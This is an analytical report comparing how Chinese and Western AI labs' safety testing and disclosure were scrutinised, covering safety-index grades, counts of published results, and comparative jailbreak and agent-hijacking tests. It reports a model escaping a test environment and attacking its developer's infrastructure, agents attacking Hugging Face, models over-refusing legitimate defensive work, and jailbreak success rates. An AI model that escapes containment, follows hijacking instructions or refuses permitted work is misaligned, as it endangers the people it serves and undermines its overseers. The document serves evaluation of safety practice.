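Mowshowitz began his review, *Kimi K2*, by noting that K2 was getting "uniformly high praise" while most people were focused on Grok. He thought K2 was plausibly the best model for creative writing, though not a frontier model overall. Among the dozens of reactions he gathered from users and researchers, some complained that K2 made up results, flattered its users or would not accept correction. None mentioned safety testing or dangerous abilities, and the closest was from a user who liked that K2 "maintains good boundaries".

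Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who wants more open-weight models from the West, compared the release of Moonshot's K2 to that of DeepSeek's R1 in his Interconnects newsletter post *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal*. He worried that the West was falling further behind on open models and called for money to build competitors. He did not discuss what Moonshot had tested.

Later on the day K2 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would delay its open-weight model, which had been due the following week. He wrote that OpenAI needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas because once weights are out, "they can’t be pulled back". K2's weights were already available for anyone to download and could not be pulled back either.

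Lambert quoted Altman's message about OpenAI's delay for extra safety tests but did not apply its reasoning to Moonshot. Much of the discussion was about whether OpenAI was losing. Many people assumed it had delayed because it was embarrassed by K2, although someone at the company told Lambert this was very likely untrue. Lambert thought OpenAI could not control such rumours while it was at a disadvantage.

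At least one company did criticise K2's safety within a week of its release. SPLX, which sells security testing for AI systems and so had a commercial interest in finding faults, wrote in *We Broke Kimi K2, the New Open Model, in Minutes* (2025) that the model "fails hard on basic safety". It was writing for businesses that might install K2, and it published the piece on 17 July, the same day as Fortune's article about Grok 4's missing report.

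xAI had given its critics more to work with. Grok had just posted antisemitic messages, and Al-Sibai treated the missing card as part of that scandal. Barak also objected to Grok's "companion mode", which he said took the worst existing problems of emotional dependence and tried to amplify them. In Fortune, Nolan contrasted the missing report with Musk's warning that AI is more "dangerous than nukes". xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, while Moonshot had not. Grok 4 was also the stronger model, and many more people could reach it, through Musk's social network X.

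K2 was popular with developers, though. Lambert reported that it had overtaken Grok 4 within days on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers pay to use many companies' models.

These differences explain the anger at xAI better than the lack of questions for Moonshot. Reviewers could have asked whether K2 could help someone make a chemical weapon, even without a scandal or a broken promise. Barak asked about such dangers in Grok 4, which xAI could still repair or withdraw.

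### Z.ai and the Seoul promise

Moonshot had not signed the Seoul commitments, so critics could not accuse it of breaking them, but Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had signed and then missed the deadline for a safety framework. It is unclear whether Z.ai published one after December 2025.

This lapse was clearer than the one PauseAI alleged against Google in 2025, which concerned a promise with no deadline.

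Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 to subscribers on 13 June 2026 and published the weights three days later. Mowshowitz, in *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model*, estimated that it was four to seven months behind the leading American models. Lambert, in Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, wrote that it went well beyond K2 and was the first open-weight model that felt right as a general agent in coding tools. Neither review mentions the Seoul commitments, discusses whether Z.ai had published safety tests, or reports any public accusation that Z.ai had broken its word.

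Mowshowitz opened the same post by endorsing Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had championed New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. He also described the post as a review of capabilities. His silence about Z.ai's missing framework is therefore weak evidence that he approved of the omission. It is better evidence that reviewers of Chinese models test what the models can do and often have no safety report to criticize. Stein-Perlman could write a long attack on xAI's framework because xAI had published one.

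Lambert said nobody knew how GLM-5.2 compared with its predecessors at hacking, which a system card would normally cover. He understood why people feared an open-weight model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which the US government considered unsafe to release. But he was more worried that one or two companies would end up controlling far stronger closed models, and he thought people should cheer for open models by default. He was defending open weights in general and did not argue that releasing them untested was acceptable.

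Lambert also reported that several Chinese labs had told him they could upload a model's weights within hours of finishing its training, a practice that would alarm many safety researchers. The labs had slowed down a little because they now had to prepare to serve the model to more customers. A few hours is too short to run a serious set of dangerous-capability evaluations on a finished model. A lab could test earlier versions during training, but Lambert mentioned the fast uploads only as an example of speed.

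The news site Axios covered Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as a matter of national competition and security. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* asked how quickly China was catching up while the US government was still arguing over how to release Anthropic's newest models. The article did not mention Z.ai's own safety testing. A second article, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), warned that users could remove the model's safety controls. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

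The accusation Z.ai faced was about copying. Researchers at the security company Graphistry told Axios that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning that Z.ai had trained it on those models' output. Mowshowitz also thought it was heavily distilled from Anthropic's Claude. Copying gets more attention than Z.ai's failure to publish a safety framework, perhaps partly because American labs lose money when a competitor copies their models, while nobody in particular loses money from a missing framework.

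Google is in some ways a poor comparison for Z.ai, since British lawmakers had little power over a company in Beijing. Mistral, which missed the same deadline, is a closer match. Showing that critics went easy on Z.ai because it was Chinese would require evidence that they treated Mistral more harshly for the same omission.

Criticism of GLM-5.2's behaviour came later. In August, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* covered an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, in which the model refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given. CAISI was less critical, calling the model's safeguards "mixed". Both findings were based on how the model behaved in tests, not on what Z.ai had promised in Seoul.

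That same month, Z.ai itself warned that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks and brought in vetted security partners for the evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic go further, allowing only registered organisations to use their most capable hacking models.

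Z.ai drew criticism despite being more open. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the launch page and warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". In September, Anthropic's security researchers wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed a meaningful threshold in building working attacks (quoted in Willison, 2026). Both companies compete with Z.ai, but Z.ai had described the danger in similar terms, so rivalry alone can't explain their warnings.

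DeepLearning.AI, an education company, was less worried. It pointed out that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks before Brockman's warning, and that early tests of other open-weight models suggested the alarm might be exaggerated. Having just described the risk, it concluded, "Keep the new models coming!" This was open approval, unlike the silence about Z.ai's framework.

### Kimi K3

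Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights by 27 July, as promised. Much of the first coverage was about the race with America. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) led with rankings and asked how long American labs could keep charging premium prices. Mowshowitz quoted another Axios headline saying that China had "just erased" the American lead. He considered this plainly wrong and estimated that K3 was at least four months behind, and more likely six.

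This time he also wrote about safety, complaining that Moonshot's technical blog post included almost nothing about risks or how to reduce them. Users had reported no sign of safeguards against misuse in biology, and he found it "a little concerning" that nobody routinely tests open models for biological risks. He argued that any safeguards would have been of limited use anyway, since users could remove them once they had the weights.

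Mowshowitz put the chance that people would regret allowing the release at about 10%, and the chance that it would turn out to be a rather serious mistake at about 2%. He thought an open model as capable as Mythos would be far more dangerous, and expected one by the end of the year unless the Chinese government stepped in.

His three reviews suggest that criticism grew as Chinese models improved, but not steadily. He wrote nothing about safety testing in his review of K2, which he did not consider a frontier model, and a good deal about it in his review of K3. But he also left it out of his review of GLM-5.2, only a month before K3, although he thought the two models were about equally close to the frontier. One difference is that GLM-5.2's weights were already public when he reviewed it, while Moonshot had not yet released K3's, so somebody could still have stopped the release.

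In July 2025, a reviewer could reasonably have said that Moonshot's K2 was too weak to need a full safety report, but by October 2026 that argument largely no longer held. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was by then ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index of benchmarks, as Willison noted. UK AISI found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

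Governments also reacted faster to K3 than they had to R1, when CAISI's results stayed unpublished for months after the release. British and American officials published a joint assessment of K3 on 23 July, a week after its launch and four days before the weights came out. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

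Nearly all of this criticism was about what K3 could do and how easily people could misuse it. Mowshowitz's remark about the blog post was one of the few complaints about missing documentation, and it was one sentence in a very long review. Google and xAI had faced whole articles about their missing documentation.

### Complaints of leniency and of bias

Some critics think Chinese labs are treated too leniently. The former official writing in Just Security called the US government's testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic", and argued that the joint assessment of K3 showed the government could work much faster. When K3 came out, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had recently joined OpenAI, publicly asked whether California's attorney general or the EU's AI Office would try to make Moonshot follow their rules. Mowshowitz predicted that neither would act for now. He also noted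 that Moonshot had not submitted K3 for the White House's 30-day review, and Ball commented that the program seemed to be truly voluntary.

Mowshowitz directed his strongest criticism at Moonshot's defenders. He accused a group of developers and investors of treating as unacceptable any suggestion that the government might discourage the use of Chinese models, even in critical infrastructure. He thought no dangerous ability in a model would change their minds. He also believed that Beijing regulates its labs, and that the same people would be outraged if anyone proposed similar rules in America.

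Other critics, including Ball himself, think Chinese models are singled out. Ball wrote that several American government departments and Congress had stopped their employees from using Chinese AI, "citing ill-justified claims of danger". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, replied that Congress had restricted only DeepSeek's models and had allowed waivers. Ball also predicted that the administration would discourage companies from using Chinese models by warning of problems such as possible backdoors, and that these warnings would not need much justification to work.

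Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, suspected a commercial motive. He told Axios that the heads of American labs would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models, most of the best of which are Chinese, unless they saw them as a serious competitive threat. Mozilla has long promoted open software, so it also has an interest in the argument. Semafor doubted that K3 was good enough to threaten the American labs but accepted that it posed real safety risks. Safety researchers and competitors can worry about the same model, and showing that a critic has something to gain does not settle whether the model is safe.

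The lack of safeguards on Chinese models also became an argument for loosening those on American models. According to Mowshowitz, David Sacks, the former White House lead adviser on AI, cited reports that K3 had completed a defensive security task that the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models refused, and concluded that American models should do anything K3 could. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic's filters blocked too much legitimate work, but said a system that must stop every dangerous request will inevitably block some harmless ones.

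Hugging Face had a similar experience after OpenAI's agents attacked it. Hall reported in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that American commercial models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall he doubted that restricting American developers would keep comparable abilities from malicious users once capable open models were freely available.

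An American model's attack on Hugging Face became public in the same month as K3. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) observed that Washington and Beijing had spent the week arguing about whose models the world should use, when the most important news was what a model had done.

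## Scorecards and counts of published safety results

Newsletters and newspapers react to whichever model has just come out, so they seldom ask the same questions of two labs. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, began grading the leading companies on the same safety questions in December 2024. In October 2026 the Californian research firm SemiAnalysis counted how many Chinese models had a published safety result. Chinese labs did badly in both studies. But SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese releases, while the Institute also graded Western companies, two of which finished below Z.ai and Alibaba.

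### How the AI Safety Index works

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The risk assessment domain covers a company's tests of its current flagship models, including dangerous-capability evaluations, and whether outsiders took part. The current harms domain covers scores on public safety benchmarks, the strength of safeguards, serious incidents and military use. The other four domains cover the quality of a company's safety framework, its plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities (existential safety), its governance, and how much it tells the public.

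The Institute's staff gather evidence from system cards, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also send each company a survey about things companies rarely publish, such as their whistleblowing arrangements. For the 2026 edition they sent 35 questions in April and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and, for the first time, xAI did not.

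Seven outside specialists then grade the companies. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each reviewer grades only the domains they know well and decides how much to weigh each indicator. One reviewer might treat a missing bioweapons test as far more serious than a missing reward scheme for reporting flaws, and another might not. The Institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then across the six domains. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the reviewers disagreed.

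Nearly all the evidence is public, and companies control most of it. The Institute admits that it can't easily tell a company with poor safety practices from one that is merely secretive, and that it must assume official reports are truthful. A lab that tests thoroughly and publishes nothing will therefore score much like a lab that doesn't test.

### Three editions of grades

The Institute uses the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and a D- is 0.7. Anything below 0.7 is a fail.

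| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

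No company has earned a B overall in any edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The winter edition, *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), concluded that even the strongest performers lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight. Its evidence ended on 8 November 2025, so it did not cover Gemini 3 Pro or Google's report on that model's risks. Tegmark, the Institute's chair, signed the statement against Anthropic even though the company has ranked first in every edition, but its C+ still indicated safety shortcomings.

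Letter grades make some changes look bigger than they are. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because it scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3, and xAI failed by 0.05 of a point.

In 2026 one American company (xAI), one Chinese (DeepSeek) and one European (Mistral) failed, and the Institute concluded that inadequate safety was "a global problem, not a regional one". That is true of the failing companies, but the three Chinese companies averaged 0.74 and the five American ones 1.78, counting Google DeepMind as American. Z.ai, the highest-scoring Chinese company, scored a third of what Anthropic did. The regional spread of failures is also partly due to how the Institute picks companies. It chooses mainly by the strength of their models but includes at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia, and Mistral was the only European company.

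Moonshot was not among the nine companies, so none of its models affected any grade, including Kimi K3, which came out after the evidence cutoff. The Institute kept DeepSeek in the group even though it had no model in the top ten at the time of selection.

The grades for each domain tell more about the Chinese labs than the totals do.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
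|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got their best grades on current harms, the domain that depends most on how models behave and least on what companies write about them. They were one step behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and well ahead of Meta, xAI and Mistral. In risk assessment, which depends on published tests, they failed and OpenAI got a C+. A reader who saw only the overall scores would think the two companies' models behaved much worse than the benchmarks indicate.

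The current-harms grades reflect more than the labs' behaviour. The 2026 edition added military use to that domain, and the reviewers were unhappy about American labs' defence work, which may explain some of Z.ai's lead over Meta. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny American allegations that they also have military ties.

### The allowance for Chinese law

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave failing grades to both Chinese companies it assessed, but cautioned readers about comparing them with Western companies. The Institute said it scored companies on norms, such as self-governance and information sharing, that are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It added that China already regulated advanced AI, so companies there relied less on self-governance.

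The objection has some force. Five of the ten indicators for information sharing concern voluntary cooperation. Companies gain credit for reporting to the G7, signing the EU's Code of Practice and the Seoul commitments, answering the Institute's survey, and endorsing an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the Institute organised. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the EU. But signatures don't seem to affect the grade much. Mistral, which has signed both the Code and the Seoul commitments, got the same D- for information sharing as DeepSeek, which has signed neither. Pointing to corporate culture also doesn't answer critics who object that information is missing, rather than that companies have neglected a duty.

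The Institute gave its later reviewers more help with the comparison. In the 2026 edition, the evidence for each domain came with a short account of the relevant Chinese laws, standards and draft rules, carried over from the previous edition. The Institute said this would reduce "systematic bias in grading". It also gave reviewers summaries of the EU's Code and of the state laws in California, New York and Illinois.

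Z.ai and DeepSeek both rose from F to D between the summer and winter of 2025, and the legal background given to reviewers may have helped them. It can't fully explain the grades, because DeepSeek fell back to F six months later, when reviewers had the same material.

In 2026 the Institute said that the ratings of all three Chinese companies "largely" reflected China's regulatory environment rather than their own safety leadership. This may explain why Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- for safety frameworks while Mistral got an F, although none of these companies had published one. Mistral might call that a double standard, since it must comply with European law. But DeepSeek also got an F, so Chinese law did not raise every Chinese company's grade, and the gap between a D- and an F can be tiny.

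The Institute's advice differed less between Western and Chinese companies than its grades did. It told Mistral and all three Chinese companies to publish a full framework. It also told the Chinese companies to stop leaving the largest risks to the government, which it called "complete passivity". DeepSeek acted on the first recommendation around the start of December 2026, when it published a policy on systemic risks with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times).

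SemiAnalysis had a low opinion of Chinese law. It argued that China regulates services already in use but does little to control how fast companies build and release frontier models, according to *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab. The binding rules mostly concern applications, content and the behaviour of AI agents. A safety framework published by TC260, a Chinese standards committee, in September 2026 covers AI improving itself, deceiving its testers and escaping from closed test environments, but it sets no compulsory limits for the most powerful models.

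If SemiAnalysis is right, reviewers had good reason to credit Chinese companies for duties such as labelling AI-generated content, but less reason to credit them for risk assessment or safety frameworks. The reviewers apparently agreed about risk assessment, since all three companies failed it.

### SemiAnalysis's count

SemiAnalysis published its count in October 2026 in a report called *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*. The count covered 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results that it could match to a named model, and found them for 31 releases, or 3.6%. Only nine releases, or 1.1%, had results available by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, almost 95%.

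The remaining 13 releases fall into neither group, so they presumably came with some statement about safety but no specific results. Antipov writes that another 16 of the 31 releases got their results after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. xAI also took 42 days with Grok 4, which drew angry articles. That delay was therefore typical of the few Chinese releases whose results came late, and most Chinese releases never got results at all.

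SemiAnalysis set a low bar for what counted as a published safety result. Its definition, quoted in ПРАЙМ's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of Reuters' story, required only a test of toxic language, privacy or jailbreak resistance, so a company did not need to publish a full system card. Of the nine releases with results by launch, only four came with tests of how safely the model behaved, and Antipov reports that only three documents covered the model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of that ability.

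SemiAnalysis did not count American releases in the same way. According to ПРАЙМ, the report says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control, whereas no major Chinese developer had released a frontier model with published tests in all three areas. This difference is real and concerns the most important models. But it rests on a general description of what three leading companies do, while the 3.6% is a share of everything that nine companies released, so the two can't be used to calculate a gap.

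A count of every American release would also show gaps in published safety results, such as those for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. xAI and Meta, the lower-scoring American companies in the Index, are not on the list of companies that publish safety results.

### Flagships or every release

The 857 releases average about 95 per company in less than six years. No company has had that many flagship models, so most must have been smaller models, variants and updates. Companies that publish many sizes of the same model will look worse in such a count even if they document their best model properly.

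The table shows the effect using one flagship from each of eight companies, plus other models the same company released at about the same time. A model counts only if its developer had published safety results for it by launch.

| Company | Flagship | Results by launch | Other releases | Results by launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | Yes | o4-mini, and GPT-4.1 in three sizes | 1 of 4 |
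| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Yes | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 1 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | No | None | – |
| Alibaba | Largest Qwen3 | No | Seven smaller Qwen3 models | 0 of 7 |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | No | V3.2-Speciale | 0 of 1 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | No | None | – |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Yes | GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 of 1 |

DeepSeek's V3.2 counts as a "no" because it was unclear whether the company had done any safety testing, a complaint made in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. GLM-5.3 Flash counts as a "no" because Z.ai first released it anonymously as Ox Alpha, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

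Among the flagships, two of the four Western models (50%) had published safety results by launch, against one of the four Chinese models (25%). Among all the releases, the Western share is four out of ten (40%) and the Chinese share is one out of 13 (8%). Counting all the releases instead of only the flagships therefore takes the Western share from twice the Chinese share to about five times it, with no change in what any company did. Most of the difference comes from Alibaba's seven smaller models. Without them, the Chinese share would be one in six.

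The totals also depend on whether late results count. If they do, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 pass, which means all four Western flagships pass. Kimi K2 also passes, which brings the Chinese flagships to at least two out of four.

These eight companies' models only illustrate how the arithmetic works. The Western models all came out in the spring and summer of 2025, when Google and xAI were at their most careless, while GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026 and was unusually well documented for a Chinese model. Choosing different flagship models could easily widen the gap.

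SemiAnalysis's own figures suggest that a better choice of models would raise the Chinese share from 3.6% but leave it very low. Reasoning models are a newer and generally more capable group, and about 7% of them had published results. The number of minor releases does not affect the finding about dangerous-capability tests, which is that SemiAnalysis found no Chinese frontier model with tests in all three areas.

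### What a fair count would need

A fair count would apply one definition to both countries' labs and start from a date when publishing safety results was already a recognised practice. SemiAnalysis's count starts in 2021, two years before even American companies had made safety commitments. The Seoul summit would be a reasonable starting point, since companies from both countries signed safety commitments there.

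A count of published results would also have to decide how to treat model families. Google's policy in 2025 was to publish one full report per family, so its variants might fail a test that requires results for each named model. The count could treat a variant as covered if the developer shows that it is no more dangerous than a model the developer has already tested. It could also weight models by capability or number of users, so that Alibaba's smallest Qwen3 model would affect the result far less than a widely used flagship. Open-weight models might deserve extra weight because nobody can recall them. Transformer wrote that DeepSeek's V3.2 was probably too weak to be dangerous, but argued that DeepSeek should have tested it anyway, because someone has to notice before release when an open model does become dangerous.

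Scorecards need separate columns for whether a model was tested and whether its results were published. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes tests by CAICT, a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government. In July 2025 CAICT reported on 15 models, two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Z.ai. It rated nine of them medium risk and only one in its safest category. Somebody in China knew how those models had done, but CAICT anonymised most of its results, so foreign users did not know and a researcher counting results for named models would find few.

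The count would also need regular updating. In December MiniMax launched its M4 model. According to Ma, the company said that during testing M4 had broken out of a closed environment and attacked the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax withheld some of the model's abilities from the public version. This disclosure is more alarming than those most Western labs make at a launch, and it came after SemiAnalysis's September cut-off.

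### How the press reported the two studies

Reuters opened its coverage of the Index's winter 2025 edition by naming Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Meta as companies whose safety practices fell short, although Alibaba Cloud had the lowest grade. Reuters' readers have more reason to know the American companies, and Anthropic's C+ was arguably more newsworthy than Alibaba's D-, but the choice gave the American labs bad press even though they scored higher than Alibaba Cloud.

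Coverage of SemiAnalysis's count differed in whether it mentioned that companies might have tested their models privately. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) used the harshest fair summary as its headline, but told readers about this possibility. ПРАЙМ's headline accused Chinese AI giants of hiding the truth about safety tests, and its article did not mention private testing. Antipov's headline said that China had thrown out its safety rules to beat Silicon Valley. But his article explained that the figures did not show that companies had skipped internal testing, and that China had never required frontier developers to test for dangerous abilities.

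None of the three articles gave a percentage for American releases or pointed out that SemiAnalysis had not calculated one. A reader would naturally take 3.6% as the Chinese figure in a comparison and assume that the American figure was close to 100%.

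## Safety tests that compare Chinese and American models

Several organisations have tested behaviour directly by giving Chinese and American models the same dangerous requests and comparing the answers. The Chinese models usually refused less often than the best American ones. But the size of the gap depends on which American models the testers included, and they usually left out xAI's Grok.

Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, ran the first of these tests that made headlines. CAISI later published reports on DeepSeek and on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 with UK AISI. The non-profit SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2. In China, the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has compared models from both countries. In each case, the testers chose which models to test.

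| Test | Chinese models | Western models | Grok included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | Six from Alibaba, two from DeepSeek | Four from Meta, two each from OpenAI and Anthropic, one each from Google and Mistral | No |
| CAISI, September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | No |
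| Shanghai AI Laboratory, February 2026 | Eight from six companies | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemma 3, Grok 4 | Yes |
| CAISI, July 2026 (safeguards) | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.5, three versions of Claude Opus | No |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 | "The most cyber-capable U.S. models" | Not stated |
| SaferAI, summer 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | No |

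### Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1

Singer, Karbasi and colleagues, from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, published their test less than two weeks after DeepSeek released R1. They randomly chose 50 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. A program then searched for a jailbreak for each request. With R1, it found one every time, an attack success rate of 100%. The test cost less than $50.

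Cisco wrote that this result "contrasts starkly with other leading models". That was true of some models, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B complied with 96% of the requests. OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26%, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims*, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 36%, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*.

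Another American model, almost certainly GPT-4o, scored 86%. TechRadar attributed the score to "GPT 1.5 Pro", which does not exist. The name seems to combine GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both of which SecurityWeek lists among the models tested. A reader commenting under Cisco's post gave 86% as ChatGPT's score, and CX Today's *Cisco Researchers Shred DeepSeek, Blast Its “Safety and Security”* interpreted Cisco's chart as showing that R1 had not done considerably worse than Llama or GPT-4o.

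R1 blocked none of the 50 requests, Llama blocked two, GPT-4o seven and o1-preview 37. The difference between R1 and Llama could easily be luck, since two equally weak models would differ by at least two requests about half the time. The gap between R1 and GPT-4o is harder to attribute to chance, and the gap between R1 and o1-preview is a real difference in safety.

Most headlines mentioned only DeepSeek. Gizmodo gave DeepSeek an F for safety and reported Llama's 96% further down in the article. CX Today discussed Llama and GPT-4o under a headline about researchers shredding DeepSeek. Capacity Media compared R1's score with the two best results in the group. Fortune (2025) repeated Cisco's claim of a stark contrast.

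Journalists had good reason to lead with DeepSeek, because R1 was the month's biggest technology story and Llama 3.1 was half a year old. They had less reason to play down Llama's score, because a company that wanted a free model to install on its own computers might well have been choosing between the two, and Cisco's test gave it almost no reason to prefer either. Several readers complained about this under Cisco's post, and one thought the only new thing about R1's faults was the country it came from. Cisco also had a commercial interest in the test, and noted that the method resembled the one in its security product, AI Defense.

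### CAISI on DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

CAISI's first big report on a Chinese developer came out on 30 September 2025. One part measured agent hijacking, in which an outsider turns an AI agent against its user. CAISI found that agents using R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents using American frontier models. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives similar ranges for detailed harmful answers, 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models.

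That gap is far too large to be luck, but CAISI's headline finding was that DeepSeek's models were more susceptible than "U.S. models", and it had tested only American models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It left out Google and Meta, although Meta's Llama had done almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's test. It also left out Grok 4, which had answered a plain request about a nerve agent even after xAI published its model card. Grok 4 had been available for nearly three months, and CAISI tested GPT-5, which was newer, so availability can't explain the omission.

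Including a weak American model would have narrowed the gap but not closed it. If four American models had complied with 8% of requests on average, and CAISI had added a fifth that complied with 90%, the American average would have tripled to about 24%, still far below DeepSeek's 94%. CAISI did include gpt-oss, an American model that is closer to DeepSeek's because it is also open-weight. But the announcement gave only an average for the American models, so readers could not see gpt-oss's result.

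The announcement also presented the results as a national victory, quoting commerce secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". It ranked the models on price and performance, and reported how often they repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported the security, cost and propaganda findings side by side. Lutnick's enthusiasm doesn't make the measurements wrong, but tests of one Chinese company's models against those of two American companies can't support a conclusion about foreign AI in general.

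CAISI's later results showed that DeepSeek's weakness against hijacking was not shared by all Chinese models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried. When CAISI used an automated system to keep improving the attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American models.

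The report was less favourable about misuse. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, even under a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software and stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

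SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or biology tasks, which sounds much worse than CAISI's "mixed" verdict. The two findings are mostly consistent on hacking, because GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend more on an openly stated bad purpose than on how dangerous the task is. By contrast, the American model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it, The Next Web reported.

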